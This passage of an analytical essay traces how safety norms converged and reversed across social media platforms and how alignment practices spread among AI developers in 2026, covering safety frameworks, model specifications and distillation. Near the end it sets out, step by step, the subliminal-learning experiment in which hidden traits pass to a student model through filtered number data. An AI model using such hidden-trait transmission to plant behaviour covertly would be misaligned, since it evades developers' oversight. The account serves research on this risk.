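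In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the surviving firms as it rejected the government's claim that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, held a monopoly. More than 3 billion people use Facebook each month, and more than 170 million Americans were using TikTok at the start of 2025. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had become much the same product, a stream of short videos chosen by software. Americans now spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts.

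The shakeout was less complete than the one in tyres, because TikTok entered the American market as late as 2018. The losers failed mostly because their sites were slow, confusing or empty, so the survivors' safety rules were as untested as those of the surviving tyre makers.

### From one page to a rulebook

American law gave these companies little reason to write rules. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post, and protects them when they remove posts in good faith. It does not protect them from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

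For *The New Governors* (2018), Klonick interviewed the people who wrote the early rules at Facebook and YouTube. Facebook's moderators worked from a single page that listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", and were mostly trained to remove whatever made them feel bad. In 2009 Dave Willner, a member of the moderation team, wrote a replacement of about 15,000 words. Facebook was by then outsourcing moderation to people in several countries, and Willner thought that even forty American students told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist. The new rules therefore relied on things a moderator could observe. For example, a threat counted as credible if it specified at least three of time, place, method and target.

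YouTube did much the same. Its moderators worked from a one-page list in mid-2006 and a six-page booklet a few months later, which grew into detailed rules and exceptions. Twitter resisted such rules until 2014, when anonymous users mounted a campaign of rape and death threats against women in the video game industry. Many people blamed Twitter's lack of policing for its slow growth, and in 2015 it banned the promotion of violence against people because of their race, religion and similar characteristics.

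Klonick concludes that the companies remove violent and obscene material mainly to protect their advertising revenue. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) gives this some support. Of the 67 platforms it covers, only two did no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions for revenue. Two platforms are too few to prove much, but a site without advertisers has one less reason to remove offensive posts.

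### Why the rules grew alike

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) gives sociology's standard account of how organisations come to resemble one another, through three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy their peers. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

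All three affected social media. In 2017 Germany passed a law, NetzDG, that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal posts. Professionals could also carry rules from one firm to another. Nicole Wong, a lawyer who helped write YouTube's rules, later worked at Twitter.

The clearest example of imitation is the removal of Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist whom the big platforms had tolerated for years. Apple removed his podcasts in 2018, and the other companies quickly followed (Douek 2020, *The Rise of Content Cartels*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, decided to follow at 3 a.m. in a hotel room after hearing what Apple had done. Douek thinks it unlikely that so many companies weighed the arguments separately and reached the same answer at the same time. Companies also attract less blame when they act together.

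### How alike did they become?

Beckert's *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) criticizes research of this kind for seeking convergence and overlooking divergence. Studies of the platforms' written rules found both.

*Characterizing Community Guidelines on Social Media Platforms* (Jiang, Middler and colleagues, 2020) sorted the rules of 11 large platforms, as they stood in November 2019, into 66 types. Facebook had all 66, YouTube 56 and the chat service Discord 18. Only five types appeared on every platform: bans on child exploitation imagery, sexualising minors, sharing intimate pictures without consent, harassment and fake identities. The first three concern conduct that was a crime in all or most US states. Only four platforms had a rule against false news.

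Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou (2023), in *Scope Creep*, traced the hate speech rules of eight platforms from their founding. The number of platforms that explicitly banned each kind of content rose as follows:

| Banned content | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in general | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Threats or incitement to violence against protected groups | 2 | 7 | 7 |
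| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hateful conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The top two rows show convergence. The fourth row shows divergence, since none of the eight platforms had a policy on slurs in 2014 and half did by 2023. The platforms came to agree that they should ban hate speech but disagreed more about what it includes. Mchangama and colleagues don't test what caused the changes. NetzDG may have contributed, but Twitter's 2015 rule came two years before it.

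*Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts and found substantial differences in structure and content. Of the passages that gave legal requirements as the reason for a rule, 73.5 per cent concerned copyright and 12.7 per cent concerned misinformation. For misinformation, companies usually appealed to community values and safety instead, and a company can revise its view of its own values whenever it likes. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 platforms and also found that mainstream and fringe sites moderate differently, so users who dislike the common rules can go elsewhere.

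### Shared lists of banned images

The companies went beyond similar rules in two areas and built common machinery. The older system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. It works like this:

1. The software turns a known illegal image into shades of grey, lays a grid over it and gives each square a numerical value. Together these numbers form a fingerprint that stays much the same if somebody alters the picture slightly.
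2. A child protection organisation adds the fingerprint to a database.
3. When a user uploads a picture, the platform calculates its fingerprint and looks for a match before the picture appears.

Klonick put the number of known images at about 720,000. According to Douek, Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. The software can't recognise an image that nobody has reported. But each fingerprint one organisation adds protects every platform that uses the database, and few safety norms have increasing returns of this kind.

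The second system applies the same idea to terrorist material. In 2016 executives resisted it because governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and one executive predicted that governments would "all come knocking" once a central database existed. After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European Union legislators threatened to pass a law if the companies did not act voluntarily. By the end of the year Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had announced a shared database, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a joint body, now runs.

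Douek's main criticism is that a shared system spreads one firm's mistake to all the others. If one platform wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda, every member becomes more likely to remove it, and the person who posted it can't easily find out who made the mistake. Even the child abuse lists have gone wrong. After a British organisation listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions in 2008, internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain temporarily couldn't edit any page on the site. Mistakes are more likely with terrorist material because journalists and human rights groups may have good reasons to post it. Members announced that they had added more than 800 fingerprints after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, but outsiders couldn't check what those were.

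A member can decide for itself what to do about a match, which limits the damage. Sharing can also prevent cruder censorship. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, had become popular with supporters of Islamic State, and its owner could not read Arabic posts well enough to moderate them. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but access to the shared database let him remove known propaganda instead.

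### The reversals

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. Within about a month of the purchase, the company had laid off roughly half its staff, restored Donald Trump's account and stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about Covid-19. In 2023 it also dropped an explicit ban on deliberately calling transgender people by their former names. It relied on Community Notes, which Twitter had begun testing in 2021, to deal with false posts. Users write short corrections, and a note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful.

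Meta followed on 7 January 2025, two months after Trump won a second term. Since 2016 it had paid independent organisations to check posts, and Facebook labelled the posts these organisations judged false and showed them to fewer people. The programme included more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025). Meta ended it in the United States and adopted notes written by users, a system that Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) describes as similar to X's. Meta also narrowed its hate speech rules, for instance by allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill.

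Meta kept other rules. OPB's *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025) reports that the company said it would focus on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and drugs.

The other survivors moved in the same direction, but not as far. In December 2024, YouTube told its moderators to leave up videos of public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, raising the limit from a quarter. In September 2025, it gave creators it had banned for false claims about Covid-19 or elections a way to return. TikTok introduced its own version of notes in 2025 but kept its fact-checkers.

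Meta kept its fact-checking for two years after Twitter abandoned the shared rules, and TikTok kept its own even after Meta's change. If imitation alone had held the rules in place, the other platforms should have dropped them within months of Twitter. The treatment of Trump's accounts fits that explanation better. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all suspended him within days of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and all three restored him between November 2022 and March 2023.

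### What changed for users

The best evidence on X comes from Daniel Hickey and colleagues, who examined English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. They found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 per cent higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and that likes on hateful posts doubled. They don't attribute the rise to any particular policy, and part of it began shortly before he took over.

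In one study of X, attaching a community note to a misleading post cut further reposts by nearly half. But most notes are never published, because too few people from opposing sides agree on them. Meta said in September 2025 that it had published 6 per cent of the roughly 15,000 notes its users had written, or about 900.

Meta's own estimates for the first quarter of 2025 show small changes. Violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of what people viewed on Facebook to about 0.09 per cent, and bullying rose by about 0.01 percentage points. Meta also said that it had halved its mistaken removals of posts in the United States. If that is right, users also gained something from the change. None of these figures measures how many false claims people saw after the fact-checkers left, which is the effect that matters most here.

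### Why matching lasted and fact-checking didn't

Law explains part of the difference. Possessing images of child abuse is a federal crime, and Section 230 does not shield platforms from federal criminal law. No American law required fact-checking, and one that did would probably violate the First Amendment. But American law requires platforms to report the abuse images they find, not to search for them, so image matching goes beyond the legal duty.

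Twitter is a useful test because the owner who abandoned other rules kept the one against known abuse images. Between March and May 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found dozens of these images on Twitter that its matching system should have stopped. The system had broken down after the lay-offs. Twitter repaired it, and nobody at the company defended the lapse as a matter of free speech.

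Financial cost explains little about which rules were reversed. Meta said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016, or about $17 million a year, compared with revenue of over $160 billion in 2024. PhotoDNA is also cheap, because Microsoft provides it for free.

The more important drawback was political. A matching system checks whether a picture is already on a list, and no political party wants those pictures to stay up. A fact-checker has to judge each new claim, and often a party's supporters believe it. Facebook conceded in its misinformation policy, which Schaffner and colleagues quote, that "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking as Silicon Valley prepares for Trump* (2025) cites research showing that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims. If so, even perfectly fair checkers would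 have flagged more Republican posts, and Republicans could reasonably have noticed the imbalance without accepting the explanation.

Zuckerberg gave a different reason for ending the programme, that it had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). But he also cited the political climate after Trump's victory, according to a report from one of the organisations that lost their contracts (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). Asked whether Meta was responding to his past threats against Zuckerberg, Trump said "Probably". Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension, and X and YouTube settled similar suits the same year. Mistakes had been a problem for years, so the election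 explains the timing better.

The change of ownership clearly mattered at Twitter, where the new owner had promised looser rules before buying the company. It can't explain the reversal at Meta, which Zuckerberg controlled throughout.

Advertisers punished X, whose advertising revenue Musk put at about half its former level in July 2023. In August 2024 X sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group that set common standards for the content ads could appear beside, and the group shut down within days. Meta changed its rules five months later, and its revenue still grew by 22 per cent in 2025. Advertisers also depend on Meta far more than they ever did on Twitter. A norm that rests on customers' disapproval is therefore weakest against the largest survivor, because that is the firm customers find hardest to leave.

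Image matching isn't permanent either. In December 2020 a change in European privacy law made it doubtful whether companies could scan private messages, and Facebook stopped doing so in the EU. Reports of abuse material from the EU fell by 58 per cent over the next 18 weeks, and legislators passed a temporary exemption in 2021. Since December 2023 Facebook's Messenger has encrypted personal messages by default, so only the sender and the recipient can read them and the company can no longer compare the pictures in them with the database. Encryption, itself a safety norm, has displaced image matching in those messages.

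### What European law held in place

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, since August 2023. Platforms must explain why they remove a post, hear appeals and let people report illegal content. The largest must also assess the risks their services create, undergo yearly audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

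The Act mostly sets procedures. Other European and national laws decide what is illegal, and a company still writes its own rules on lawful speech, including most false claims. It must enforce these rules diligently and fairly, but it can change them. X could therefore drop its Covid-19 rule in Europe as easily as in America. In May 2023 X also left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which had no penalty for leaving.

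Meta kept its fact-checkers in Europe when it dropped the American ones. The EU's Digital Services Act may have been a reason, since a company that removes a safeguard has to account for the added risk. But Meta also kept fact-checkers in countries with no such law, so general caution about foreign governments, or a plan to test the change at home first, would explain the decision equally well.

In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X. The charges concerned misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, not what X allows its users to say. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country.

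## Whether AI is heading for a shakeout and who would survive

The shakeouts in browsers, cloud computing and social media are largely over, so we can see whose rules lasted. AI is at an earlier stage. Two American companies earn far more than the other specialist developers, but at least nine other firms still train capable models. One of them, Amazon, released its first downloadable model only in December 2026.

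### The industry in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest companies whose main business is building AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss in the same quarter | $0.6 billion | at least $10.9 billion |
| Committed future spending, mostly on computing | $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Funds available | $147 billion in September | $130 billion in December |

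Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its share sale, as summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures are leaks and estimates. The revenue figure comes from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), the commitments from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the funds from *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The loss is the least certain figure. Landymore (2026) put it above $10.9 billion in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, but gave $13.5 billion three weeks later.

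The spending commitments only make sense if both companies keep growing. Anthropic's equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and OpenAI's nearly 19 years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second, and Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below plan.

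Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also train advanced models and can pay for them from their other businesses. According to the research group Epoch AI, these three, OpenAI and Anthropic were the five developers with the most computing power in late 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into a single score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Parekh puts OpenAI's best model level with Fable 5.2.

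The strongest competition from outside this group comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag in days by taking each model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looking back to when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

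The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

### Signs that a shakeout has begun

Computing costs have risen too fast for most companies to keep up. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

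Several start-ups stopped competing well before costs reached that level. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. In 2024 Amazon hired the leaders of another developer, Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which then stopped training large models from scratch. In China, 01.AI gave up training its largest models in early 2025. All four companies continued to exist, so a count of firms would not show that they had stopped competing.

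xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the investment site inter.capital, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year from a direct competitor. SpaceX still develops models, but a weaker developer could drift out of the business in this way if its computers became worth more to a rival than to its own researchers.

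Funding may also be getting harder to raise. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 8 per cent and those in CoreWeave by 12 per cent, although Nvidia was also hurt by its chief executive's difficult Senate hearing the day before. No developer closed as a result, but developers with large losses depend on investors' confidence, and several could fail together if investors lost it.

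### Signs that it has not

Nobody has yet shown that the number of AI developers has fallen sharply. New ones are still entering, whereas entry largely stopped in the industries that Klepper and Simons studied. Amazon has started making open-weight models, and Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, still publishes large ones. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product.

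Klepper recommended spin-offs as a remedy for industries that had closed to new ideas, and Anthropic began as one. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. So far, people with unwelcome ideas about safety have been able to leave and start a company, though the next group would need far more money.

The leaders also keep changing places. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led in March, and Anthropic set the record in November. The February and March leads were only about a point, well within the margin of error, so the top models may have been level. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in revenue in 2026, despite having had far less computing power in 2025, which Epoch thinks is almost certain.

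If a shakeout were pushing the smaller developers aside, we would expect their models to fall further behind, but Raschka's figures show no such trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The average lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose only slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

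### How well Klepper's explanation fits

Klepper argued that large firms win by spreading research costs over more sales. His argument seems to fit AI well because, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy*, a model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Suppose a $1 billion training run would raise any developer's revenue by 5 per cent. Anthropic, with annual revenue of $68 billion at its third-quarter pace, would gain $3.4 billion. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would gain $250 million and lose money on the run.

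But a developer can keep training at a loss if someone else will pay. OpenAI spends its investors' money, while Amazon, Google and Meta can use profits from cloud computing and advertising. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so by Klepper's reasoning they should be much further behind than they are. One reason they aren't is that following costs less than leading, because developers can learn from published research and from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

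In Klepper's model, the leader profits from an improvement until rivals copy it. In AI, copying seems to take only a few months, which leaves little time to recover the cost of a training run. Competition is already affecting prices. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although its total revenue still rose. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model at 60 per cent of the price.

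AI also differs from most software in that every answer uses computing power, so costs rise with sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but its operating expenses grew by $6.9 billion. The added expenses included a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and expensive short-term computing that the company expects to replace. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charge and stock-based pay, still fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

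The television makers that lasted longest had come from radio, which suggests that firms with earlier businesses may also survive an AI shakeout. Google and Amazon brought data centres and customers from theirs, and could outlast a specialist with better models if investors stopped funding losses. For now, the most expensive part of the industry is concentrating while new firms keep entering the less expensive parts. A shakeout is plausible, but it would probably require investors to lose confidence or the leaders to pull further ahead of the followers.

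### Does safety practice help a company survive?

Anthropic is the obvious test, because it presents itself as a safety company and has grown faster than its rivals. It told investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares in November, in the largest initial public offering ever, and on 4 December the shares were 45 per cent above the offer price.

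The sale shows that a formal commitment to safety need not drive investors away, but it is much weaker evidence that the commitment attracted them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and adds that the lead could be fleeting. Landymore credits its coding tools. The timing also counts against safety as the main cause. Anthropic has described itself as a safety company since 2021, but its annualised revenue was only $1 billion at the start of 2025. A commitment that hadn't changed can't by itself explain the sudden growth that followed, whereas better coding models can.

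Safety work may still have helped to make those models better. A business that lets a model edit its software wants one that follows instructions, protects passwords and admits when a task has failed. Training a model to behave this way makes it both safer and more useful, and customers can see at least some of the difference. The cord tyre was similar, since it was less likely to blow out and also lasted longer. But testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon protects strangers and gives the customer nothing. Business demand for trustworthy models therefore probably rewards some alignment practices but not others. Measuring the effect would require comparing developers with equally capable models but different safety records, and there are too few developers to do that well.

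Anthropic has so far survived a conflict with a government customer. In February 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic's revenue then grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter. Claude also became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States just after the dispute, so the refusal may have won some customers. But Anthropic had been running television adverts that mocked ChatGPT for carrying advertising, so the effect of the refusal is hard to isolate.

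A smaller company might not have coped so well. Wartime bomber contracts helped decide which aircraft makers later had a place in the civilian market, and AI developers that depend on public contracts could be just as exposed. Anthropic still treats the matter as a danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists the Pentagon among its risks.

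Lawsuits have been cheap for the largest developers. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case over pirated books, about eight days of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Families who blame chatbots for suicides have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Cases like these could favour careful companies, but they could equally favour rich ones, which can afford the lawyers and damages.

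Delaying a release may hurt an AI firm's competitive position more than any other form of caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for those 64 days, customers could have downloaded a model with the same score on the day Fable went on sale. But if Moonshot needed Fable's release to build Kimi, the delay would have slowed Kimi too, and Anthropic would have lost less of its lead.

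Anthropic doesn't seem willing to make this sacrifice alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Investors may therefore have accepted Anthropic's safety commitments partly because they expect them to cost little. On the present evidence, safety practices help a company survive when customers notice the benefit, but no case shows that they help when they are expensive and benefit only outsiders.

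### One survivor, a few, or two rival camps

If only one developer survived, its practices would be the industry's practices. It would have less reason to cut corners, since no rival could undercut it, but customers and dissenting staff would have nowhere else to go. The condition for keeping a costly rule would lose its term for matching rivals, leaving only the penalty. A new owner or a change of mind could then end a norm across the industry at once, as Musk's purchase of Twitter did within that company.

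A single winner looks unlikely while OpenAI and Anthropic are level, unless one of them pulls ahead by using AI to do AI research. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If improvements in AI speed up further improvements, the advantage of size that Klepper described could become much stronger than it was in the tyre industry.

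If the survivors were a few American firms, they would be more like the browser makers. They could agree on a common rule and a date for it, and one legislature and one large government customer would have influence over all of them. That would make a shared safety norm easier to establish but also easier to destroy, because a hostile administration could put pressure on every survivor at once. Some evidence supports this outcome. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to late 2025 was American, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But for this to happen, Chinese developers would have to lose ground, or the American government would have to keep their models out. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided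 against it.

If the survivors came from both the United States and China, no single legislature could bind them all. An American fine would have little effect on a Chinese developer with few American sales, and each government might see safety rules as a handicap in competing with the other. Users can also remove the safeguards from downloadable models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Even if every American company followed the same norm, a model without it would be available a few months later.

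At the current lags, this outcome is the closest to the present situation. Two sets of norms could then last, with neither becoming the industry standard. The norms most likely to spread between the two groups are those that protect the company following them. A developer is among the first to suffer when its model disobeys its staff, so American and Chinese companies both have a reason to prevent that. Neither has the same selfish reason to stop its model from helping a stranger attack somebody else.

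## How alignment practices spread between AI companies and model generations

Even if American and Chinese developers keep separate norms, some practices will spread between companies. A developer can copy a rival's published rules, hire its staff, adopt its tools or train on its models' answers. Within one company, an old model's behaviour can also carry over to the next model without anyone choosing it. How easily a practice can be reversed may depend heavily on how it spread.

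### Published rules

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that began at one AI company and became common. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them:

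| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the release of dangerous models | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Defined levels of dangerous ability | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

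Every company has a procedure for changing its framework, but four have set no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The frameworks also cover different threats. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover hacking, but only six cover AI that speeds up AI research, and only three name misalignment or loss of control.

Anthropic and OpenAI use some very similar wording in their weapons thresholds. Anthropic's covers help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's applies to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". One company may have copied the other, or both may have consulted the same experts.

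The frameworks spread because a specialist organisation had a ready-made idea and governments then pressed companies to adopt it. Market share doesn't explain the spread, since Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI or Google in 2023. These are the normative and coercive pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described, and they can work without a shakeout. They have worked less well in China, where no company appears on METR's list, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. A framework is also easy to reverse because the company that wrote it can rewrite it, as several have.

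Model specifications have also spread, but companies have mostly adopted the type of document rather than one another's text. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a short constitution in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI released one version under a Creative Commons licence that gives up its copyright. Anthropic did the same with its 2026 constitution, so anyone may copy these texts. Microsoft still wrote its own, a 37-page draft code of conduct published in September 2026 that will guide its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

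OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of direct instructions to the model and includes a chain of command that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution relies more on Claude's character and judgement, and is meant to explain to Claude why it should behave in certain ways.

The three companies do agree that their models should not resist human oversight. OpenAI tells its models to support human attempts to correct them or shut them down. Microsoft's draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, though it says it may loosen this rule later. Such a rule protects the company that follows it, so it should spread more easily than most.

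A company that copied a rival's specification word for word would still have to train its models to follow it. Even OpenAI's own models don't always follow its Model Spec. In the company's tests, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

### Staff and shared tools

Staff who change companies bring methods that published documents leave out. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a way to train a model from people's choices between pairs of its outputs. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. A third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and in 2024 to Anthropic. All three companies came to use versions of the method. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, so the idea of a safety framework may also have spread partly through staff moves.

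It is hard to tell whether methods spread through staff moves or through publication, because the 2017 paper was available to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have had staff in common, but their specifications still differ. A company won't forget a method it has learned, but it can lay off the people who apply it, as Twitter did.

Tools spread more quickly because they have to work together. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting AI models to outside files, databases and programs. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. As more AI companies supported the protocol, toolmakers had more reason to use it, and the tools they built made it more useful to AI companies. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, much as Netscape had handed SSL to the IETF.

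As with robots.txt, companies have more reason to keep the protocol's format than to follow its safety rules. Applications are supposed to get a user's consent before a model uses a tool, but the designers acknowledge that the protocol can't enforce this, and an application that skips the step still connects. The first version also had no standard way to check who was calling a remote tool. The designers added one in 2025 but made it optional.

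### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation can pass on behaviour to a company that has never read the other company's rules. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July.

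In distillation, a student model learns what its teacher's answers openly show. A student trained on a million of Claude's answers to programming questions would learn to write code, and probably to explain it much as Claude does. It would learn little about what Claude refuses to do, because few programming questions call for a refusal and the student's developer could delete any refusals. A rival's safety rules would therefore survive distillation only if the developer wanted them or didn't bother to remove them.

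Answers may also transmit traits that nobody can see in them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with freely available models:

1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as the wolf, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
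2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers.
3. They trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

The model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers, but in up to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers generated by another model that favoured wolves.

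The effect was strong, but it depended on the model's name and on the training method. Each conversation began with an instruction that told the model its name, and changing that name between training and testing could remove the effect. When the researchers told a model called Qwen that it was ChatGPT in both training and testing, 97.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves. When they used the false name in training but its real name in testing, 0.9 per cent did. The effect also disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

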